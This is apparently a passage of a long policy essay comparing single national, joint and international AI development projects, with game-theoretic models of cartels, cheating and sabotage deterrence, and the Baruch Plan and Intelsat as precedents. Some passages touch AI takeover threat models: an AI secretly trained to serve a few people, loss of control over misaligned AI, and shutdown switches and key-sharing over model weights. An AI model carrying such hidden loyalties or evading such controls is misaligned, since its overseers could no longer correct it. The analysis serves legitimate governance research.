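Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best models to keep up with one another, which gives everyone else access to them, whereas a single project could keep its best model for itself and the government. Someone inside the project could also more easily train the AI to secretly serve a few people, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice. A single project would probably also work more closely with the White House than any of several companies could, because there is only one president.

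A charter could require the project to sell access, but its managers could abandon that policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. As a compromise, the project could only train the basic models and test their safety, while many private companies adapt them and sell the results. That would spread the benefits more widely, although everyone would still depend on one supplier. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest limiting a leading company's advantage without a merger, by requiring it to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

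Power is already quite concentrated. Gibbons compares the heads of the leading AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone, because each can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But if the head of one company makes a bad decision, the others can still build AI to defend against the consequences.

Some critics think that having several projects is itself dangerous. If a single misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, every additional project is another chance of building one. As with theft, if each project had an independent 5% risk, three projects would have a combined risk of about 14%. The objection is serious, even though the real risks would not be independent, because the companies use similar methods, and a single project could be riskier if it was rushing to beat China. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe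 from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others in the field do, and they accept that a high enough risk could outweigh their worries about power. Someone who put it at 50% could accept most of their reasoning and still reasonably prefer one project, provided that it would use its lead to slow down.

### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom proposes leaving AI development to companies that anyone in the world can invest in, under the ordinary laws of their home countries. The government could still block dangerous products, vet technical staff and place its own representatives inside a company. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force out foreign shareholders. Bostrom expects property law to hold up better than a newly invented institution, and thinks that a company and a government could check each other. The Manhattan Project had much weaker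 checks. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

Bostrom also argues that open investment is fairer to the rest of the world. A project that belonged equally to all Americans would exclude about 96% of humanity, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.96, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, so fairness is not the strongest argument for the model. A stronger one may be that foreign governments and rich investors would have a stake in the project's success. The project could limit any single country to perhaps 20% of the shares and reserve the shares with the most votes for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules.

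Bostrom thinks the choice between one company and several depends on what the main danger is. If AGI resembles earlier technologies, several companies should bring faster progress and lower prices. If the main danger is misaligned superintelligence, one company with a secure lead would have more freedom to pause.

In the version with one company, the government would have to be strong enough to shut down the company's competitors, yet unable to take over the company itself. Bostrom's protections against a takeover include placing data centres abroad and giving a group of foreign governments cryptographic keys with which they could jointly switch off the American data centres after a seizure. It is hard to imagine security officials agreeing to this, and keeping copies of the weights in more countries would make them easier to steal. Bostrom also accepts that shares in the company would not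 currently be enough to persuade America's rivals to give up their own programmes.

The version with several companies isn't a monopoly, but it is much easier to sustain because it is close to what already exists. Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 brought the industry a little closer to it.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. It did not have to merge any companies to create this monopoly, because no private industry was building bombs. The case is therefore more useful for judging how long a national monopoly lasts than for judging how to set one up.

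The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the sole owner of plutonium, enriched uranium and the plants that produced them in quantity. Almost all information about making these materials or building weapons was secret from the moment it existed, even if it came from someone outside the government. Anyone who passed it to another country to harm the United States could be sentenced to death. To protect the American monopoly, the Act also ended cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. This helped to turn Britain into a competitor, which began its own weapons project in January 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952. The United States had also offered to give up its monopoly under international control, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union refused the terms.

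Soviet agents had obtained the most valuable secret, a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, before the law existed. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave it to them in June 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet project one or two years, which suggests that without it the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years instead of four.

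Most of the work of building the Soviet bomb was industrial, and stolen drawings couldn't replace it. Soviet engineers had to mine and purify uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium. Soviet physicists had studied nuclear fission since before the war, and in 1951 they tested a design of their own that was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb.

The United States and Britain also tried to buy up the world's uranium, much as the United States now restricts chip exports. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good ore. The Soviets found enough in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. In July 1949 the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

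An AI monopoly would be harder to protect than the atomic monopoly was. Fuchs's information was useful only to a country with reactors, whereas anyone with a few dozen suitable chips can run stolen model weights. The government kept atomic bombs out of public hands, but AI developers have to sell their models, which lets followers distil them. Chinese developers are also less than a year behind now, while the Soviet Union was four years behind in 1949, even with the help of spies. A secret AI project might also be harder to detect, because training a model releases nothing like the radioactive debris that an American aircraft detected within days of the Soviet test.

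Chips are the main advantage an AI monopolist would have over the United States when it alone had the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union needed to find uranium ore, which turned out to be fairly common, while China needs to reproduce some of the most complicated machines in the world to make advanced chips. AI could also increase a country's lead by speeding up its own development, which atomic bombs couldn't do. Even so, the American atomic monopoly ended after four years, although the government owned the project, secrecy laws protected it and it had no domestic competitors.

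### Whether China would merge its developers

The Chinese government could probably force a merger more easily than the American government could. It has more influence over private companies, in some cases through small stakes with special rights, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to stop it. In 2015 it merged the country's two big train manufacturers, which had been undercutting each other abroad. But the state already owned both, whereas Alibaba and Tencent are private companies with foreign shareholders. Much of China's progress in AI has also come from smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

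In an earlier and much looser attempt to organise the AI industry, China's science ministry named a "national team" in 2017 and gave each company its own field: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. All four later moved beyond their fields and built large language models.

The Chinese government has not announced a plan to merge its developers, and at present it has good reasons to keep them separate. Competition between dozens of companies has kept China within months of the frontier, and their open-weight models have won customers abroad. The best argument for a merger is that chips are scarce, and many companies are repeating similar experiments with too little compute. China could deal with much of this problem without a merger by pooling data centres and giving the most promising developers priority.

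An American national project would make China more likely to combine its own companies, because it would give Beijing a reason to hurry and an example to follow. China could then have its own state project within a year or two, and each country would have a monopoly at home while competing with the other abroad.

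## When governments would join a joint monopoly, stay outside or cheat

To turn two national monopolies into one, governments would have to close their separate programmes and share a project. Each would have to prefer joining to staying outside, and keeping the rules to breaking them in secret.

Economists know this problem from cartels. In 1983 Claude d'Aspremont and co-authors published the standard conditions for a stable cartel, which are that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In 1994 Scott Barrett applied the conditions to environmental treaties, where a country can enjoy cleaner air without signing or paying. Restraint in AI works similarly, because a country that holds back from dangerous development also protects the countries that don't.

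### An agreement among ten states

Suppose that ten equal states can each hold back or carry on. Each state that holds back gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1, but loses 3.5 by doing so. No state would hold back alone, since its net loss would be 2.5. If k states hold back together, each member gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
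|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 |

An agreement of four states is stable. If one left, the other three would lose 0.5 each by continuing to hold back, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing. A fifth state stays out because it already gets 4 from the others' restraint and would get only 1.5 as a member. States would leave a larger agreement for the same reason. The ten states together get 26 from an agreement of four, compared with 65 if they all held back.

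More states join when restraint requires a larger sacrifice, but the agreement then does little good. If each state gives up 9.5, the agreement works only with all ten states and none of them would leave, but each comes out only 0.5 ahead. Barrett found the same pattern in his treaty models, where self-enforcing treaties attracted many members mainly when they achieved little.

A joint monopoly could offer its members more than safety. If only members may use its models, each gets an extra benefit, a. Outsiders use the best model they can find elsewhere, which is worth s to them. In an agreement of all ten, a member gets 10 − 3.5 + a, and it would get 9 + s by leaving. Everyone therefore stays if:

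a − s ≥ 2.5

If a is 4 and s is 1, the difference is 3 and all ten states stay. If a competitor then improves its model and s rises to 2, the difference falls to 2, and each state would gain 0.5 by leaving. The agreement no longer holds, even though neither the danger from AI nor the monopoly's own model has changed. Because the comparison is the same for a group of any size, members would keep leaving until the group was so small that one more departure would end it.

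If a is 4, the outside model can be worth at most 1.5, less than two-fifths of the value of the monopoly's model. That limit is hard to meet when open-weight models are only months behind. If outside models gave users four-fifths as much value as the monopoly's, a would have to be at least 12.5, more than three times the cost of restraint.

Members could make up the difference by penalising outsiders, for example with tariffs. When s is 2, a penalty worth 0.5 is enough. They could also raise a by improving the monopoly's models or cutting its prices for members. But to keep access exclusive, the monopoly would have to turn away customers in every country outside the agreement, who would then buy from its competitors.

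### Why two governments matter most

Real states are far from equal in AI. Suppose instead that two large states' restraint is worth 3 each to everyone, and eight small states' restraint is worth 0.5 each. The total is still 10, and restraint still costs a large state 3.5. The two large states can form a stable agreement by themselves. Each gains 2.5 from it, and if either left, the other would stop too, because continuing alone would lose it 0.5. The pair would provide six-tenths of the possible benefit whether or not the small states joined.

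This makes an agreement easier to negotiate but also dependent on relations between two governments. A superpower that stayed out would damage a joint monopoly by continuing its own development and by selling models to everyone else. If the United States stayed out, so would the three leading developers, and s might well exceed a. China's absence would matter somewhat less at first, because its best models are behind, but Chinese developers could serve the customers that the monopoly turned away. Most other governments would have little effect on s or a, except for the few that control a critical step in chipmaking.

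### Cheating over time

The analysis so far has covered only states that leave openly. A state could also remain a member, keep its access to the shared models and secretly train its own. The other members can deter this by threatening to abandon the agreement once they find out.

Let the cheater gain g in each period until the others detect it after T periods, and lose l in every period after that, compared with what it would have had by complying. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. Adding up the discounted gains and losses, a government complies if:

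g(1 − dᵀ) ≤ l × dᵀ

If g and l are equal, dᵀ must be at least one-half to deter cheating. With d at 0.95, the other governments must detect cheating within 13 periods. The table gives the longest detection delay that still deters cheating.

| Loss compared with gain (l/g) | d = 0.95 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 periods | 3 periods |
| 1 | 13 periods | 6 periods |
| 3 | 27 periods | 13 periods |

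If a period is a month, a discount factor of 0.95 makes a benefit a year away worth 54% as much as one today. Few governments are that impatient about everything, but one that expects to lose the next election, or expects the agreement to collapse anyway, may give the future little weight.

Inspectors may also miss a breach. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, models inspectors who have a fixed chance, ψ, of noticing cheating in each period. Cheating for one period leaves a government no better off if the gain is at most ψ × d/(1 − d) times the agreement's value to it per period. With d at 0.95, that limit is 19 times the per-period value if detection is certain, but only 1.9 times if inspectors notice one breach in ten. Dasdan also proves that if this arrangement fails, no other can sustain permanent restraint, as long as the worst the others can do to a cheater is to race too.

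#### When cheating could win outright

The threat deters cheating only if the other governments can still carry it out. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. If a secret project could instead produce a decisive advantage, the cheater might never suffer the threatened loss.

Let q be the chance that a cheater wins such an advantage before the others find out, and let w be the advantage's value to the cheater in each later period. The cheater's expected loss after detection then falls from l to (1 − q)l − qw. Suppose g and l are 1, w is 5 and d is 0.95.

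| Chance of a decisive advantage (q) | Longest delay that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 periods |
| 10% | 6 periods |
| 15% | 1 period |
| 17% or more | None |

Above one-sixth, the cheater expects to be better off even after the agreement ends. Patience then undermines cooperation instead of supporting it as it normally does, because a patient government gives more weight to years of dominance. Faster detection still helps by giving the cheater less time to win, which lowers q. But if the race could end within months, inspectors would have to detect cheating much faster than the 13 periods in the simple case suggest.

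Aarne and Petrie put the decision in a single inequality. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If winning is worth V, an uncontrolled race has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, and the first cheater wins with probability q, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

V × (1 − p) × q < 1

With V at 1.5 and p at 10%, the first cheater would need more than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think good inspections could keep the chance below that. But their conclusion depends heavily on V. If V is 2, meaning that winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56%.

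Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes cheating look less attractive than it is. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than see humanity destroyed. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in the first case falls from 74% to 61%.

The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning values the race at 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8), so it would turn down an equal agreement worth 1. It would accept if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the weaker side offered concessions worth a little over 8% of the agreement's value. Concessions may therefore be enough to persuade a government with a small lead to join, though they would have to increase as the lead grew.

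### Why models of the race disagree

The value of winning is also central to a wider disagreement about the incentives in the AI race. Some researchers think the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Others think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. An agreement needs strong enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma it mostly needs to reassure each side that the other will hold back.

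*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a very simple argument that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that slows down to improve safety always becomes less secure, because the formula has no term for disaster. The paper leaves this out because it treats defeat as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a future one. That may accurately describe how some officials think, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the omission.

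Dasdan does include catastrophe and still finds that everyone accelerates. If its competitors hold back, a developer or country may capture the market or gain a strategic advantage by accelerating. If they accelerate, it has to do the same or fall behind. If both claims are right, the only equilibrium (an outcome in which nobody would gain by changing course alone) is for everyone to accelerate, even though they would all prefer that everyone held back. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, Dasdan presented this as an established result for AI. In a later version, the result depends on acceleration being the best choice in both cases, and Dasdan argues for that only informally.

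Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject this argument for the case where the competitor holds back. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that, on those assumptions, a race could provoke a war, produce an AI that nobody can control, or give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. A state that expected its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too.

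In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. By their description of the game, a state that races alone should get 2 and one that holds back alone should get 0, although their table swaps these two numbers. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability x, it can expect 10x from holding back and 2x + (1 − x) from racing. Holding back is the better choice once x exceeds one-ninth, or about 11%.

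Such a low threshold supports their view that inspections could be far from perfect, but it depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each side would need to be 50% confident that the other would hold back. Protecting a state that holds back alone would also help. In the original example, raising the value of holding back alone from 0 to 0.5 lowers the necessary confidence from 11% to about 6%. Askell and colleagues similarly include having little to lose from cooperating alone among five factors that favour cooperation between AI companies.

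#### The assumption that divides them

The two sides disagree about whether a state would want to race if its rival did not. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state that is sure to win gains by racing alone if V × (1 − p) is more than 1, where V is the value of winning and p is the risk of catastrophe. If V is 1.5, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below a third and a trust dilemma when it is higher. If V is 10, which Aarne and Petrie consider possible for a state that values extra territory and resources as much as those it already has, the race is a trust dilemma only when the risk exceeds 90%.

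In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a hostile follower tempts the leader to cut safety, and a fully hostile team considers defeat as bad as disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets disaster be much worse than any defeat. In its model, two states choose between racing and pausing, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control. The harm from losing control, C, is measured relative to the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which the better state usually wins. In the last column, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice.

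| Outcome | Evenly matched states | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

The same model therefore produces a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending on the value of C. Restraint is also easier when the winner's prize is smaller. If winning safely is 0.7 better than losing safely, instead of 1, evenly matched states can sustain a pause once C reaches about 0.8. The row in which only the leader pauses shows a risk for a joint monopoly, since the government with the best AI could want restraint and still have no partner.

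Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise C as governments see it. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence about what governments would give up. Most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and in February 2026 the American delegation in India rejected global governance of AI.

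The effect of knowing a rival's progress also depends on when each side can act. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's progress, because a team that knows its rival is close can cut safety just enough to win. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, so each can use what it learns about the other to retaliate as well as to cut corners.

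In this model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster that ruins both companies becomes possible if either company's AI gets ahead of that research. In one example, safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI. The companies then can't sustain restraint if the hazard of racing (the rate at which a disaster is likely to arrive) is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, either permanent racing or permanent restraint can sustain itself, but above 1 permanent racing can't. If safety research advances at 90% of AI's maximum speed, these limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a company that slows to the speed of safety research gives up little growth.

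In the middle range, restraint also depends on how quickly each company can see what the other has built. Detection can be slow because developers already use models internally before announcing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Greater danger can partly make up for poorer monitoring. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the figures from the first example, the longest tolerable delay in detection becomes about seven times as long when the hazard rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

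Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But a company that paces itself in their model still develops and sells AI, whereas a government joining a monopoly would close its own programme. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about arms control only for superintelligence. They expect it to fail for AI in general, because civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable and inspectors would learn too much about a country's economy and armed forces.

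A monopoly on frontier models would have to cover products that companies already sell. Each new model brings its maker revenue, and none has caused a catastrophe so far, so governments have good reason to expect a high payoff (V) and a low probability of catastrophe (p) from the next one. This makes the monopoly closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a ban on superintelligence would be.

### Whether rivals would sabotage a monopoly

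Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of a return to racing can deter cheating if other members detect the cheating soon enough. If detection is too slow, or a cheater could win outright, members need a harsher punishment. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models what happens when careful developers can slow down careless ones by giving up some of their own speed. If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, carelessness spreads even though safety would be better for the group when the risk of disaster from carelessness is between 33% and 78%. Copying a rival's last move doesn't help. A penalty severe enough to stop both sides' progress makes safety prevail throughout that range. However, Han and colleagues warn that punishment can suppress innovation when the risk is too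 low to justify it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that states would punish one another in this way without a treaty. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. If the bid succeeded, the other states would be at that state's mercy, and if it failed because the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. The rivals could interfere with training runs, launch cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. Because states would know this, Hendrycks and colleagues expect no state to try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

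If they are right, a monopoly that left out China or the United States would be in constant danger of attack. One that included both would be much safer, and its members could use the same threat against a cheater. In the earlier example with w at 5, a 30% chance of a decisive advantage made cheating worthwhile however quickly the others detected it. If sabotage stopped two out of three such attempts, the chance would fall to 10%, and the others would have six periods to discover the project.

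Deterrence requires both sides to be able to detect a dangerous project and attack it, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). A government without this ability has no credible threat, and a government that fears losing it soon may attack early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that well-funded projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. A state might hesitate to start a war over a training run, and its rivals might expect it to hesitate.

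Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement could need careful maintenance. They recommend that states make their data centres more transparent, build them far from cities, and tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular actions. Transparency would reduce the danger of attacks based on bad intelligence, and remote sites would limit deaths in an attack. Neither measure would help much against a project that had become able to withstand everything short of bombing, although even a well-defended project needs a steady supply of electricity and chips, which rivals could disrupt from outside.

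It is harder to agree on what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list escalation thresholds among the problems without a neat technical solution. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, the use of a nuclear weapon, but AI improves with every release and no single model obviously marks the start of a bid for dominance. A threshold set too low would threaten ordinary commercial development, while one set too high might not be crossed until the developer had copied the weights to other sites.

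Katzke and Futerman agree that rivals might attack, but they see the threat as a reason to avoid a race rather than a way to keep the peace. A project gives its rivals a reason to attack if it keeps its secrets, and lets them keep up if it doesn't. They cite a war game about advanced AI in which countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war. War games are weak evidence of how real leaders would act, because leaders have much more to lose than the players.

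Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that governments would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built the bomb. Sabotaging AI projects could be cheaper and easier to deny than an air raid, so governments might do it more readily. But a covert attack that delayed a rival by only a few months would do less to deter the rival from trying again.

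## Designs for an international project and the precedents for them

A government asked to close its own AI programme will want to know how many votes it would get in the joint one, who would hold the model weights, and what would happen to countries that stayed out. Hausenloy and colleagues leave most of this open in their proposal for MAGIC. Forethought's 2026 plan gives figures for nearly all of it and includes a draft treaty. Earlier attempts to put a powerful new technology under one international body offer some help in judging both proposals. Governments failed to do this with atomic energy in the 1940s, but succeeded for a while with communications satellites.

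### MAGIC, the only permitted developer

MAGIC would be a highly secure facility and the only place in the world where it would be legal to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger training runs and would check one another's enforcement. They would also keep a directory of AI chips, and stop exports of chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that had not signed or did not comply. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would stay legal everywhere.

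Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing the project with a first group of supporters, and think it could grow out of separate national moratoriums. Any country could join, but most members would take part only in the moratorium. The few people working on the most advanced research would face background checks, monitoring of their private lives, prison for leaking secrets, and a ban on similar work after they left. Members would share the benefits "equitably", starting with scientific discoveries and later including profits.

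The proposal has no voting rule, and it does not settle who would own the model weights or what an equitable share is. A government could hardly sign without knowing whether the others could outvote it on releasing a model. These gaps are understandable because Hausenloy and colleagues set feasibility aside, but the proposal provides little evidence that such a body could last.

MAGIC's proposed starting point is also out of date. Its researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, make them safer, and move on to stronger ones only after proving the first ones safe. GPT-4 was the frontier in October 2023. Anyone can now download Kimi K3, which is far more capable, and a moratorium on training would not change that. MAGIC would start years behind publicly available models, and until it caught up, its members would get worse models from the project than from outside it.

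### An "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote Forethought's plan, which he also posted online as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He based it on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan matters more to that supply chain than most of these countries, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China and every other country could buy shares later, and so could very large companies, but the companies would not get votes.

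| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Members would vote in proportion to their equity, so the United States, with 52%, could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would be 14.7 percentage points short. The other founders together have 15%, so on paper it would need support from nearly all of them or from some of the later members.

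This check could fail because companies and individuals can't vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. MacAskill's summary of the plan prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). The draft treaty omits this rule, on which the allies' influence depends. The omission may be an oversight in what MacAskill presents as unfinished work.

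The project itself would own the models. It would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

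The founders would also hold the encrypted weights jointly, so that no government could open them without five others. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method, can do this. The project picks a polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and gives each of the nine countries one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five give no information about it. This protects only stored copies. A model ordinarily has to be decrypted to run, and a government could then seize a working copy from a data centre on its soil, which is why the shutdown switches matter. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

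#### What outsiders would get

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had not attacked a member and had verifiably not trained a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. It would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted use of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. The benefits are meant to make staying out peacefully more attractive than racing the project or stealing its weights. A country in good standing still could not buy chips as good as an H100, because the draft treaty lists that among the benefits of membership.

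The training limit is high by today's standards. It is about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5, and 100,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach it. An outsider that already had the chips could therefore train a very strong model without breaking the terms. The project could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but each cut would ban training runs that were allowed when outsiders agreed to the terms.

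### The case for a short monopoly, and its author's doubts

MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly for the period when AI systems begin to do AI research themselves. He expects far more work to go into safety once there are AI researchers to do it, so a month's delay would be worth more then than earlier. A monopolist could delay at that point, and could also postpone the uses of AI with the most military value and ban the most dangerous uses.

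The huge training runs the project would need to get far enough ahead would probably bring AGI sooner. MacAskill would "gladly trade" that for more control over when development stops and starts. It is a bad trade if the project never gets a decisive lead, because the world would then have faster AI development and the same competition.

The cost may be the more immediate obstacle. MacAskill writes that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one ten times larger would cost $10 trillion. Members invest in proportion to their equity, so the United States would pay $5.2 trillion, or roughly nine months of all federal spending. He admits that this might be politically difficult and would prefer to start soon, while training runs are cheaper.

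Even so, MacAskill supports the idea only tentatively. He worries that the regime would be unlike anything governments have tried, that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions, and that power would be more concentrated than under well-regulated private development. A project led by democracies might also exclude China and so provoke a race or a war. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan because he now thinks it more likely that AI-driven research will speed up progress only moderately, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Together, these two outcomes would remove most of the case for a monopoly.

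MacAskill also has to explain why the United States would give up any control. Allies could offer money, researchers and priority access to chips. They could also threaten to withhold lithography machines, close their markets to American AI, or build a competitor, as Europeans did with Airbus. MacAskill thinks these threats would be much more believable if American leaders expected AI to transform the world within a few years. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable in scale to electricity or the internet, in which case he expects a joint project to be less likely.

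### The Baruch Plan, 1946–1948

The idea of making one international body the only legal developer of a technology comes from early nuclear policy. In March 1946 a committee of the US State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which argued that inspections alone could not prevent countries from building atomic bombs. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for weapons, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess at its owner's intentions. The report proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and the plants that process their output. Any other such mine or plant would then be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it.

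The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no government could get far ahead of the others by seizing those on its soil. MacAskill's division of the data centres follows the same logic.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that violators should face swift and certain punishment, and that no country should be able to escape it by using its Security Council veto. The plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working.

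Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed keeping the veto and reversing the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls.

Each side proposed a sequence of steps that left the other exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveyors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs and could decide to keep them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed the only bombs in the world before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Keeping the Security Council veto would have let a permanent member block its own punishment, but removing it would have left the Soviet Union dependent on a United Nations in which the United States could usually count on a majority.

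On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor in Moscow five days earlier. The vote had no practical effect without Soviet consent. By mid-1948 the commission had reported a deadlock, and a Soviet veto had ended the matter in the Security Council.

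Better drafting might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, months before anyone proposed international ownership. The plan's failure is therefore fairly weak evidence against international ownership itself, and stronger evidence that a country that is behind but catching up will not stop on the leader's terms.

That makes China harder to include in either design. Under Forethought's plan, China could buy at most the 23% of equity that is for sale, plus a small part of the shares reserved for countries in good standing. Blocking a major decision would take more than a third of the votes. China would therefore have to stop its largest training runs first and accept having no veto in a body led by the United States, terms close to those the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

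### Intelsat, 1964–2001

Intelsat avoided this problem by starting without the rival. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) is the most detailed account of Intelsat as a model for AI. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a global satellite system. The telephone company AT&T was already planning its own system, which would probably have served only rich countries. Congress headed off that plan in August 1962 by creating COMSAT, a private company with a public mandate to build a global system with foreign partners.

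The United States negotiated only with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. It kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poorer countries to demand equal votes. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology and accepted the best terms they could get. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) opened for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress acted.

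#### The American vote

Votes depended on expected use of the system, and the United States began with 61.0% of them. (Forethought's report gives 60.1%, but the treaty's nineteen quotas add up to 100% only if the figure is 61.0%.) Later members could hold no more than 17% between them, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share therefore could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or 50.6%.

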